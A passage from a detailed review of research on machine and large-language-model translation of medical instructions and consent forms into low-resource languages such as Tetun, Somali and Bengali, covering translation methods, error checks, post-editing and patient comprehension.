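**Whole documents.** Merx and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash (first row) did about as well as NLLB, Meta's translation-only system, when both translated sentence by sentence, and did better only when given the whole document. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, scored 2.0 points higher with the whole document, while the smaller Gemma 3 scored 0.2 lower. A second automatic score showed no gain for any of the three, so having the whole document may improve consistency of wording more than accuracy. When another language model listed the errors,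 it found fewer critical ones in Gemini's translations than in NLLB's, but more omissions.

Adding a few sample translations to the prompt takes little work, but how much it helps varies. Ten examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 7.6 points in Bislama, the national language of Vanuatu, but by only half a point in Tetun. The Bislama texts were transcripts of speech, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing the model what style to use.

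**Glossaries and past translations.** *TULUN* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) describes a translation tool for small organizations. A translation-only system writes a first draft. The tool then looks up the English words and two-word phrases in a glossary and finds the most similar sentences among past translations. It passes all of this to a general model, which corrects the draft. Users can see the glossary entries and past sentences the tool found, and can add more.

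The Tetun test used materials from Maluk Timor, a health organization in Timor-Leste, which had a glossary of 2,698 entries and about 1,000 translated sentences. The researchers set aside 451 of those sentences for the test. The first draft scored 35.8 and the corrected version 47.9, but most of that gain came from using Gemini, which scored 44.1 with no help. Using the glossary and past translations raised the score about 3 points above the score with ten examples.

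Even those 3 points may partly reflect spelling. De Jesus and Nunes found that ignoring hyphens, apostrophes and accents when scoring their own Tetun translations raised the chrF++ score by 2.4 points. A model can learn from past translations which spellings an organization prefers, and using those spellings raises the score whether or not the medical information is correct.

The tool can also make translations worse. When a weaker system wrote the Tetun draft, the final score was 34.3, about 10 points lower than Gemini scored alone. In a separate test on general texts in six languages, the tool improved on NLLB in five but lowered the score in Rundi, a language of Burundi, by 1.3 points. The model had used the glossary to replace words that were already correct. Without the glossary, the Rundi score rose slightly.

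Still, one line in a glossary can supply a medical term that the system has never learned, which the next two methods cannot do.

Nigatu and colleagues also measured the overall effect of having Llama 4 reword the English and of translating through Arabic. Both methods increased the number of error-free discharge translations, rewording more so, and both reduced life-threatening errors without eliminating them. Both also introduced new errors. They conclude that neither method makes translation safe when the underlying system is poor. They add that resolving an ambiguity can backfire, because the patient may then get a wrong instruction that reads clearly.

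**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on chosen examples. de Jesus and Nunes trained several open models on 39,077 medical questions and answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had translated into Tetun. The best model, Gemma 4 12B, improved by almost 6 percentage points on 325 US medical licensing questions in Tetun. The result is encouraging for a Tetun health chatbot, but it does not show that the model translates better. Gemini also translated the exam questions, so the model may have improved partly by learning Gemini's version of Tetun. When the Seattle hospital tried to adapt its neural translator, the translations improved little.

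**Dedicated multilingual systems.** A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers needs a model it can download. On the hand hygiene course, the largest version of NLLB scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3 and 2.5 points higher than Gemma 3, according to Merx and colleagues. NLLB is less than a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's size, which makes it cheaper to run. But it doesn't cover Tetun, and Nigatu and colleagues dropped it from their main study of Amharic and Tigrinya after it did poorly in a trial run.

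Nearly all of these gains are in automatic scores. The exceptions are the two methods that Nigatu and colleagues tested, where native speakers and a physician judged the risk. Health professionals also rated Tetun translations that Gemini made with ten examples and a spelling pass, in a study by de Jesus and Nunes. These translations fell further behind a human translator's in fluency (3.86 out of 5, compared with 4.33) than in medical accuracy (4.18, compared with 4.53). Nobody rated a version without the examples and the spelling pass, so it is unclear how much they helped.

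### How far the tests lag behind the models

Many doctors are adopting AI translation before better evidence is available. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite an American Medical Association survey, published in February 2025, in which 57% of US physicians said they already used AI translation or planned to within a year. The models available to them change every few months, but studies with human raters take much longer.

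Wu and colleagues, for example, published their ratings of Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese translations in April 2026, but they had generated the translations in September 2024. They used the versions available on the public chat pages that month, so nobody can repeat the test on exactly the same systems. The table shows how old the models were in some studies from 2026.

| Study | Published | Models | Human ratings of translations |
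|---|---|---|---|
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024 | Yes |
| Anyaegbuna and colleagues | March 2026 | Four models from late 2025 | No |
| Li and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, from 2024 | No |
| Wu and colleagues | April 2026 | Public chat versions of September 2024 | Yes |
| de Jesus and Nunes | November 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025 | Yes |

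As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have had people rate medical translations into a low-resource language by a model released that year. One study may have done so for a common language. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, published in August 2026, experts rated translations by Gemini, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without knowing which model had produced each one. Gemini came first and ChatGPT last. But the study used only five reports, and its authors call the ranking a snapshot that may not hold for later versions. They recommend using such translations only after a radiologist has reviewed them.

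Some human ratings of AI translation come from researchers who translate medical questions to test AI models. For *ArogyaSutra* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the questions into seven Indian languages. Practitioners who knew the languages reviewed a fifth of the test questions and gave an average rating of 4.27 out of 5. The score is good, but the study had no professional translation for comparison, and results on exam questions may not carry over to discharge sheets.

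The ratings in *CLINIC* (2025), another such test, show how hard these averages are to interpret. Bilingual reviewers rated translated health questions 3.45 in Somali, 3.41 in Swahili and 4.44 in Spanish, but 3.47 in French and 4.03 in Hausa, a West African language. These scores don't consistently follow the usual gap between high- and low-resource languages. Each language had only 25 samples and different reviewers, so the low French score is more likely due to strict reviewers than to poor French. The model also had expert translations of the source documents to work from, which a doctor writing for one patient does not have.

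*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical tasks in nine languages, but it mainly measured whether they answered correctly, which it acknowledges may miss inconsistent terms or lost clinical nuance. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model can write a good discharge sheet in Swahili, for example.

Not all of the more recent work shows improvement. In March 2026, *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* reported a higher rate of critical errors in machine-translated Bengali cancer booklets than in professionally translated ones.

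Models released in 2026 may well make fewer errors in Haitian Creole and Somali than those from 2024, but no study has compared the two generations on the same human-rated test in a low-resource language, so the size of any improvement is unknown. A hospital could measure it by keeping a fixed set of its own instructions, with professional translations, and having the same raters score each new model's output. For Tetun, anyone can start with the 100 human translations and the ratings that de Jesus and Nunes released, although future models may train on them because they are online.

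## How can errors be caught before the text reaches the patient?

When a doctor uses software to translate a discharge sheet into Somali, the doctor usually cannot read the translation and the patient's family cannot read the English original, so neither will notice if the translation omits a medicine. Someone who reads both languages could compare the texts, but the doctor used software because such translators are scarce. Researchers have therefore tried several automatic checks that don't require a speaker of the language.

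### Translating the text back

Back-translation is the check doctors are most likely to know, because translation apps let users reverse the direction with one click. The doctor translates the Somali text back into English and compares the result with the original. If a medicine is missing from the Somali, it will probably be missing from the new English text too.

Back-translation can mislead because it is also done by machine. It can add an error that was never in the Somali, or repair one that was, for example by turning "insecticide" back into "antibiotic". A bad translation can also produce a perfect back-translation if the software translates word for word. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking manuals for farm machinery, reviews the research on back-translation and gives the idiom "tit for tat" as an example. Translating an idiom literally can produce nonsense that still translates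 back into the original. English words left untranslated also come back unchanged, so a back-translation doesn't show whether a Tagalog-speaking patient knows the word "stool".

The same review reports that round-trip scores for meaning match human ratings well when researchers compare whole translation systems, but only weakly for single sentences. Back-translation is therefore more useful for choosing a translation system than for approving an individual patient's sheet.

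Having a different model do the back-translation barely changes the similarity score. Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared 1,550 pairs of back-translations, one by the model that had written the translation and one by a different model, and the average score differed by less than 0.001. The largest change was for Claude Opus 4.5, whose translations scored 0.011 lower when other models translated them back. Models therefore inflate the scores of their own translations very little, but a second model can infer the intended meaning of a flawed translation just as well as the first.

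In low-resource languages, the translation back into English is also unreliable. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) passed texts through sequences of languages and counted how many came back with a quality score of at least 80 out of 100. With African and South American languages, an average of 59.2% of texts met this threshold for Gemini 3 Flash and 32.0% for the next-best model. Passing a text through several languages is a harder test than translating it into one language and back. Still, a doctor who has a text translated into Somali and back and gets garbled English cannot tell which of the two translations went wrong.

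### Scoring the translation

Quality estimation software predicts a quality score from the source text and the translation alone, so the doctor doesn't have to compare texts. Some versions also highlight words that are probably wrong. A hospital could set a minimum score and send any translation below it to a human translator.

Automated evaluation systems are better at ranking translation tools than at judging single passages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of automatic scores with human ratings in 16 language pairs. Scores from large language models were the best at identifying which translation tool was better overall. Older measures did better on single passages, but they need a human reference translation. The evaluation systems were also still poor at locating errors and grading their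 severity, and some gave good scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

How closely automatic scores match human ratings varies a lot among low-resource languages. Li, Wang and colleagues found that, without a reference translation, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and human ratings ranged from 0.40 in Hausa to 0.76 in Luo. Their own, much smaller model averaged 0.58, but its correlation was only 0.24 in Emakhuwa, compared with Gemini's 0.48. Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, was absent from the text used to train the smaller model's underlying model.

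Quality estimators can also disagree with each other. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.50 between two widely used estimators in Bengali, but 0.03 in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. A hospital that switched from one estimator to the other for Bhojpuri would flag an almost unrelated set of translations.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared four automatic scores with native speakers' ratings of 315 translations in each of three languages. The scores matched the ratings no worse in Bengali (an average correlation of 0.29) than in Thai (0.24) or Chinese (0.09). All three correlations are weak. Correlations tend to be low when nearly all the translations are good, which may explain the Chinese result. LaBSE, the similarity score used in the encouraging results for Haitian Creole leaflets,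 did worst of the four, with correlations of 0.18 in Bengali and −0.02 in Chinese.

### Sixty-five physicians and a Chinese translation

A check is useful in a hospital if it leads to better decisions. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw a back-translation of each sentence, and 30 saw a label from a quality estimation system showing whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

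Bilingual physicians judged 15 of the 28 translations adequate, so a doctor who gave patients every translation would have been right 54% of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult sentences. The table shows how often the physicians decided correctly for some of these sentences.

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
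| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics, with doses and times | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation worked much better for dangerous errors, which the labels often got wrong. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk, the system put two in its top category and five in the middle one.

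Overall, though, the labels helped more than back-translations. Mehandru and colleagues scored each physician on a scale that rewards confident correct decisions and penalizes confident mistakes. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations, a change that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with back-translations were worse at recognizing adequate translations, probably because clumsy English in the back-translation made good Chinese look bad. They may therefore have caught some dangerous errors only because they were more suspicious of all the translations.

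That may be acceptable where a rejected sheet goes to a translator the same afternoon, but where no translator is available, the patient goes home with a sheet in English. The physicians had little confidence in either tool for clinical work, rating the quality labels 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6. They said they most wanted a simple verdict on whether a translation was correct, with the location of any errors and medically meaningful categories.

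The quality estimation system dates from 2021, and newer ones may give better labels. The experiment also covered a language with plenty of text, where back-translation is fairly reliable.

### Asking both texts the same questions

A doctor comparing the original English with its back-translation can still overlook a changed detail. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes software that checks for such changes by asking questions. A language model lists the facts in each English sentence and writes questions about them, about three per sentence. It then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the original says to take a tablet for seven days, one question might be "How long should you take it?" An answer of "seven weeks" from the back-translation would reveal the error.

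The researchers first inserted errors into COVID-19 texts in five languages, including Tagalog. Answers based on the original and on the translation differed much more when an error changed the meaning than when it only misspelled a word. About a quarter of the questions asked for a number or an amount, which is useful for checking doses. The software had trouble detecting small changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". It writes all its questions from the original, so they would probably never cover a sentence that the translation model had added.

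The results were less impressive with real translation errors in biomedical texts. The software correctly accepted or rejected 75.8% of translations, compared with 68.9% for a similarity score based on back-translation and 63.8% for a standard quality estimator. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only when about five answers disagreed, was right 74.2% of the time. Since passages had only 3.4 questions on average, that rule must have accepted nearly everything. Most of the translations were probably acceptable, and the full method may have been only slightly better than no check.

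Ki and colleagues expect that, at worst, back-translation will add errors and make the software flag too many translations. That is plausible with a strong system in Spanish or French. The assumption is less safe for Tigrinya, where back-translation can also correct errors and so hide them. The test on real errors included no low-resource language.

### A second model as judge

A hospital can also give both texts to another language model and ask it to list the mistakes. This is easy to set up, and the model can explain each mistake in plain English. Researchers now use models to evaluate many kinds of tasks, and in English the models' judgments often match people's.

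A model used to judge translations may know a low-resource language no better than the model that wrote them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 studies that used models as judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. It found inconsistent verdicts, too much trust in those verdicts and widespread reliance on a single judge. It also warns that judges often overrate text in low-resource languages. Models tend to prefer their own output too, so a hospital should at least avoid having a model grade its own translation.

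The hospital's prompt also affects how accurately a model scores translations. Li, Wang and colleagues got their good results after giving each model five rated examples in the language, and the models did significantly worse without them. Asking a model to mark errors before giving a score also made its scores less accurate, though a reviewer would want the errors marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.63 to 0.59, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

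In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in 30 languages, the judge compares only the original English with the back-translation into English, so it doesn't have to read a low-resource language. Models make this comparison reliably, but the result again mixes errors from both directions of translation.

### Which check helps people most?

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of help for judging translations. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether COVID-19 information in Spanish was safe to share with a neighbor. Each person judged 20 translations, half of them safe, first alone and then with one kind of help.

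| Help | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| A model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Highlights did not significantly improve decisions, probably because they marked Spanish words that the participants could not read. Explanations most often led participants to abandon correct decisions, yet participants found them as helpful as back-translations and question tables. People seem to do better when they compare two English texts themselves than when they rely on a model's assessment.

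People who used question tables did better than people who used back-translation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The question-table group was also somewhat better before getting any help, and back-translation produced a slightly larger improvement (18.7%, compared with 16.1%).

Even the best group was wrong almost a quarter of the time, in a language that software translates well in both directions. Most groups were also worse at spotting bad translations, which matters more for safety, than at recognizing good ones.

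### Rules for numbers, doses and negations

The most dangerous details in a discharge sheet, such as numbers, units and drug names, are often the easiest for software to find. A simple program can list every one in the English and look for it in the translation. Such a program would have caught the omission when Google Translate left "amoxicillin" out of an Amharic instruction but kept the dose. A shortage of online text in a language such as Somali or Haitian Creole should affect this check less than the others, because digits stay the same.

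A program that checks the numbers in a translation still needs some knowledge of each language. Arabic and Bengali have their own digits, and a Russian translator writes 0.5 as 0,5. "Twice a day" expresses a number without a digit. An English word left untranslated can be misread as a number, since "once" means "eleven" in Spanish. The program also has to check each number together with its unit. If it compared only the numbers, it would accept a change from "5 pounds" to "5 kilograms" and reject a correct conversion to 2.27 kilograms.

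Negations are harder for a program to check. English usually has a separate "not", but Amharic builds the negation into the verb, so the program needs its grammar and not just a word list. Many medical prohibitions also contain no negative word. A program that counted negatives would find none in "Hold the kidney medicine" or in the Chinese version that told the patient to keep taking it, so it would approve the translation.

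No published study seems to have measured how many errors such rules catch in patient instructions. The nearest evidence comes from Mehandru and colleagues' experiment, where physicians checked the pair of sentences on antibiotic doses and painkillers by eye. They mostly caught the antibiotic problem but mostly decided wrongly about the painkillers. Testing the rules would take little work, because researchers could run them on translations that people have already rated.

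### Having a translator correct the draft

None of these checks can approve a text on its own, and US rules require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts. The translator can correct the machine's draft, which is called post-editing. Brewster and colleagues ran the most thorough hospital test of post-editing so far.

The researchers took 20 instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had typed for individual patients. The texts averaged 75 words and covered the hospital stay, warning signs and medicines. On December 1, 2024, they had GPT-4o translate each one into six languages with a single short prompt. Linguists at a translation company corrected these drafts, while other linguists at the same company translated the English from scratch. Forty-two raters, a mix of linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, then scored all three versions in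 random order, without knowing which was which.

The Armenian drafts improved the most. Raters gave GPT-4o's drafts 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, the corrected drafts 3.9 and the professional translations 3.6. Post-editing took 7.1 minutes per text on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. The last two columns compare each version's overall quality with that of the professional translations.

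| Language | Minutes, post-editing | Minutes, from scratch | Time saved | GPT-4o alone | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | 81% | Lower | Similar |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14% | Much lower | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | 44% | Similar | Higher |
| Chinese (simplified) | 7.4 | 18.8 | 61% | Lower | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | 81% | Much lower | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | 45% | Similar | Higher |

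Raters could also name a favorite. Across all languages, they chose the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional translation 28.4%. For Armenian, they chose GPT-4o's uncorrected draft only 5% of the time.

The corrected draft and the professional translation were produced by different people, so the corrected draft may have been better because the Armenian editor was the better translator. A draft may also help a good translator by supplying phrasings to choose from and making it harder to skip a sentence by accident.

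The researchers tested only one model and 20 short texts. Seattle's instructions had a median length of 243 words, and post-editing a text of that length at the same pace would take about 23 minutes.

### Why did Somali take only four minutes?

Better drafts did not always take less time to edit. Of the six languages, GPT-4o's drafts were best in Spanish and Bengali and worst in Armenian and Somali, yet editors needed only 3.9 minutes to correct a Somali draft, less than half the time they spent on a Spanish one. The Armenian drafts did take long to edit, as their quality would suggest. Editors saved less than two minutes per text and probably rewrote much of the draft.

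After quick edits, the Somali drafts still scored below the professional translations for adequacy and fluency, although they scored high on both. The two versions were about equal for meaning (4.0 for the corrected drafts and 3.9 for the professional translations), clinical risk and overall quality.

The reviewer may have relied too much on the draft and approved errors they would not have made themselves. Brewster and colleagues mention this as a general risk of reviewing AI output, but they did not test for it, and their results do not prove it happened in Somali. The editor may instead have fixed errors that could hurt a child and left clumsy sentences alone, which would fit the scores equally well. Or the editor may simply have worked fast. The linguists timed themselves, and with so few texts, one person's habits could produce most of the differences in the table. Only two of the Somali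 raters scored adequacy and fluency, so the shortfalls in those scores are also uncertain.

Over-reliance is well documented in other medical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. A translator who has checked fifty good Spanish drafts may similarly trust the next one and miss a wrong dose.

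Reading a mammogram is a different task from comparing two texts, so we cannot use these figures to predict how many errors a translator would miss. Checking notes that doctors dictate to speech recognition software is more like checking a translation. According to *For the record*, a review of such software, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers found omissions especially hard to spot because they had to notice missing text. Translators who correct a language model's draft face the same difficulty.

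A hospital could measure over-reliance directly by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the editors correct. It would have to remove any the editors missed before giving the sheet to a family. Researchers could also count how many of GPT-4o's original errors remained in the Somali texts, which would show whether the editor had worked quickly or carelessly.

### The languages with the fewest reviewers

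Judging by the error rates, hospitals need translators more for Somali and Haitian Creole than for Spanish, even though Spanish translators are easier to find. Nobody seems to have counted qualified medical translators by language, but the shortage has affected research. Anyaegbuna and colleagues used automatic scores partly because expert evaluators for low-resource languages are scarce.

Even when reviewers are available, they may disagree about a translation's accuracy. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two medical experts per language rated the accuracy of 300 translations. Their ratings fell in the same broad band (good, middling or poor) for every French sample but only 53% of the Yorùbá ones. Swahili reviewers agreed every time, so the problem does not affect all African languages. The Yorùbá reviewers had more to disagree about because Yorùbá has fewer settled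 medical terms than French and the translations were worse. A hospital that relies on a single Yorùbá reviewer may therefore get a verdict that a second reviewer would not share.

When reviewers are scarce, an automatic check can help choose which translations they read. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 translations into English from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Reviewing only the 20% that looked riskiest after back-translation would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. A score that combined how unusual the source text was with how much the translation differed from other models' versions would have caught 71.0%. The researchers deliberately included many risky passages, which makes them easier to pick out, so a hospital should expect worse results.

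This kind of sorting works only where most translations are good. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in about 10 of 148 machine-translated sections in Spanish and about 136 in Somali. If a translator had time to review 30 sections in each language, a check as good as the one based on back-translation would leave three or four faulty Spanish sections unreviewed, while even a perfect check would leave about 106 faulty Somali sections unreviewed.

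Every Somali sheet therefore needs a human reviewer, at least with software of that quality. For Somali, post-editing may help more than sorting. At the speeds Brewster and colleagues recorded, one Somali translator could correct about 15 short instructions in an hour but translate only three from scratch. For Armenian, post-editing adds less than one sheet an hour.

Those times leave out the administrative steps and the wait in the translation company's queue, which can turn 20 minutes of work into several days. When many sheets are waiting, saving a Somali translator 17 minutes per text shortens the queue, but it does not help a family leaving the hospital at four in the afternoon if staff cannot reach a Somali translator until Monday.

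## Does translated information help patients understand and decide?

For a patient to give informed consent to an operation, the doctor must disclose what it involves, what it may achieve, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. The patient must also understand this information and be free to refuse. A correct translation provides most of the disclosure, but it does not guarantee that the patient understands or chooses freely. Discharge instructions need no signature, but patients still use them to decide, for example, whether to finish their antibiotics or go back to the hospital at night.

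### Where a correct translation can still fail

The text first has to reach the patient. In *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* (2026), Tse, Squires and colleagues found that only 55% of Spanish-speaking patients in a California children's health network had activated their online accounts, compared with 86% of English-speaking patients. If the network posted a perfect Spanish translation of a test result only to those accounts, it would miss almost half of the Spanish-speaking families.

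Some patients cannot read the translations they receive. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues, 2025), a Pashto-speaking caregiver said that some people cannot read or write their own language and so don't know how to use Google Translate.

An accurate translation doesn't add information missing from the original, so a patient who can read the instructions may still not know what to do. For example, "Watch for signs of infection" is easy to translate correctly, but it doesn't list the signs a parent should look for. When Austad and colleagues had physicians rate discharge instructions on six topics, advice on self-care scored lowest, at about 52% of a perfect score, whether or not the patient preferred English.

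Patients also have to trust the text enough to act on it, and someone who has seen software make mistakes may ignore a correct instruction. Finally, patients need a way to ask questions. If the phone number on a Somali sheet reaches a receptionist who speaks only English, a mother who is unsure whether her child's fever is high enough to matter has to guess.

### What professional language help achieves

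Some of the clearest evidence on understanding comes from spoken explanations. In *Prohibiting Babel* (2025), Gerger, Graf and colleagues studied 90 patients in Vienna whose doctors explained general anesthesia to them by phone before surgery. Thirty patients spoke German fluently. The other 60 spoke too little German to follow the explanation, so the researchers randomly assigned half of them a professional interpreter and half a lay one, such as a relative or friend.

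Afterward, at least 97% of the patients said they had understood, but those with lay interpreters did worse on factual questions. Depending on the question, 27% to 67% of them could recall the information, compared with 73% to 100% of patients in the other two groups. The rule about eating before anesthesia was remembered by 11 of the 30 patients with lay interpreters and 26 of the 30 with professional interpreters. That rule matters because food in the stomach can get into the lungs during anesthesia.

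Among patients with lay interpreters, 30% reported hearing nothing about side effects, compared with 3% in the other groups. The doctors knew which kind of interpreter each patient had, so they may have explained less when a relative struggled to keep up. Whether or not they did, the study suggests that a hospital cannot test a translation by asking patients whether they understood it.

*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a 2023 review, describes a hospital that installed interpreter phones at patients' bedsides. The share of patients with limited English who gave adequately informed consent rose from 29% to 54%. The evidence on health outcomes is more limited. The review found one study in which patients without an interpreter at admission and discharge were more likely to be readmitted, and another in which readmissions fell while a hospital expanded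 its interpreter service. Neither study can rule out other causes. The review also excluded written translation.

The best evidence on written text concerns medicine labels. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a 2021 review, found three studies in which patients were more likely to demonstrate the right dose if the instructions were in their native language. *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels*, a 2024 review, found one study in which bilingual labels considerably improved understanding.

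Translation does not always change what people do. In *The impact of translated reminder letters and phone calls on mammography screening* (2020), Beauchamp, Mohebbi and colleagues report two trials in Melbourne with Arabic- and Italian-speaking women who were due or overdue for breast screening. In the first, 1,032 women received a reminder letter either in English only or in English with a professional translation. Within two weeks, 37.4% of those who received the translation had booked an appointment, compared with 38.9% of those who received only English. The confidence interval rules out a benefit of more than 4.5 percentage points.

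In the second trial, 195 women overdue for screening received either a phone call in their own language or no call. Of those assigned to calls, 64.2% booked, compared with 6% of the others. This does not prove that the language made the difference, because nobody called the comparison group in English. The callers could also answer questions and book the appointment on the spot, which a letter can't do. The women in the letter trial had all been screened before, so many probably knew what the English letter was for.

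### A booklet that few readers understood

In Brewster and colleagues' post-editing study, family caregivers rated translations but were not tested on what they had learned from them. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, which treats Bengali as a low-resource language, seems to be the only randomized trial to have tested what people learn from machine-translated patient information.

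The researchers recruited 123 healthy adults in London who preferred medical information in Bengali or Sylheti and could read Bengali. Sylheti, a closely related language, no longer has a standard script of its own, so many of its speakers read Bengali. The volunteers imagined that a friend or relative had just learned they had myeloma, a blood cancer. Each volunteer read a booklet about treatment, translated by either Google Translate or a professional, and then answered questions about it. The booklet's most important point was that the medicines would not cure the disease but could help the patient live longer and better.

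| | Google Translate | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who knew the main goal of treatment | 25% | 23% |
| Readers who knew the medicines cannot cure myeloma | 39% | 48% |
| Readers who knew both | 16% | 15% |
| Critical errors in the booklet | 11 | 1 |
| Independent quality score, out of 100 | 51 | 73 |

Google Translate's version was clearly worse. It turned a statement that the medicine would help "kill as many myeloma cells as possible" into an instruction for the patient to kill them. Yet its readers understood about as little as readers of the other version, and rated the language about as clear.

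The trial does not show that the errors were harmless. So few people understood the professional version that a bad translation could hardly have lowered comprehension much further. On the second question, which was true or false, both groups scored below the 50% expected from guessing (the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong). The trial was also small, and its results are compatible with one version tripling the odds of understanding. The main test covered only the aim of treatment, so a reader could pass it even if the booklet gave a wrong dose.

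The trial does show that a professional translation of a simple text can fail. The English booklet already followed a European standard for easy reading. The researchers suggest that low health literacy (difficulty finding and using health information) may be one cause, but they did not measure it. Patients might have read more carefully than the volunteers because their own treatment was at stake, or less carefully because they were ill and frightened.

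No published study seems to have tested whether machine-translated text in a low-resource language changes patients' decisions or health. The London trial comes closest, but its volunteers were not making real treatment decisions.

### Consent forms

One or two weeks later, 92 of the London volunteers came back for a simulated consent consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Half were assigned the usual English consent form, and the others a new form with a professional Bengali translation between the lines of English. Of those with the bilingual form, 60% (27 of 45) understood that treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 34.8% (16 of 46) of those with the English form. The bilingual group were also more confident that they had understood. They scored higher on a broader test of six points, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the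 researchers adjusted for age, education and similar factors.

Volunteers attended in small groups, and people who hear the same explanation tend to give similar answers, so the result is less certain than it looks. Still, it is the best evidence that a translated form adds something even when a professional interpreter is present. The researchers think that volunteers benefited from reading the information themselves, and that interpreters could read out the Bengali for specialist terms instead of translating them on the spot. Even so, 40% of the people with the bilingual form did not understand the aim of treatment.

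Consent forms are harder to translate than most discharge sheets because small differences in wording can change what the patient agrees to. In Russian, for example, "lechit" means to treat and "vylechit" means to cure, so adding the prefix "vy-" by mistake could change a description of treatment into a promise of a cure.

Words for probability are also risky to translate. European medicine leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. If the translation uses everyday words, patients may think that most people get a "common" side effect and that nobody gets a "rare" one. Numbers are safer, although some patients find "1 in 100" hard to interpret.

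Patients' understanding of their right to refuse often depends on small words. In "You may refuse," the word "may" gives permission, but it can also express possibility. A translation that says "you will perhaps refuse" no longer tells patients that they have a choice. Even a correct translation may not be enough, because a patient may worry that refusing an operation will anger the doctor or end all care, which a form cannot detect.

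When the patient's language has no settled word for a medical term such as "biopsy", a language model may spell the term out in the local script, so that the patient can pronounce it but not understand it.

Das, Shetti and colleagues asked two models to write consent forms for five eye operations in Hindi and Kannada, a language of southern India. In their *Comparative Evaluation of Gemini 3.0- and ChatGPT 5.0-Generated ... Consent Forms* (2026), two ophthalmologists per language scored the forms out of 10 without knowing which model had written them. In Kannada, Gemini 3.0 averaged 8.8 and ChatGPT 5.0 averaged 7.7. ChatGPT often got standard eye terms wrong or spelled out English ones.

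The raters disagreed a lot. In Hindi, one preferred Gemini and the other ChatGPT. For cataract surgery in Kannada, one gave Gemini's form 8.5 and the other 5. The models also wrote the forms from scratch, so there was no English original to compare them with. A hospital whose staff do not read Kannada would have no easy way to notice that a risk was missing. Das and colleagues did not test whether patients understood the forms. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the content and readability of Korean forms and also did not study their readers.

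Many patients get no translated consent form. In records from 2004 to 2006 at a San Francisco public hospital, 41% of patients with limited English had a consent form in their language or one signed by an interpreter, according to *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes*. More recently, *Clinical trial recruitment of people who speak languages other than English* reported that 64 of 139 centers in a children's cancer research network had no money to translate consent forms.

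### Making the text simpler

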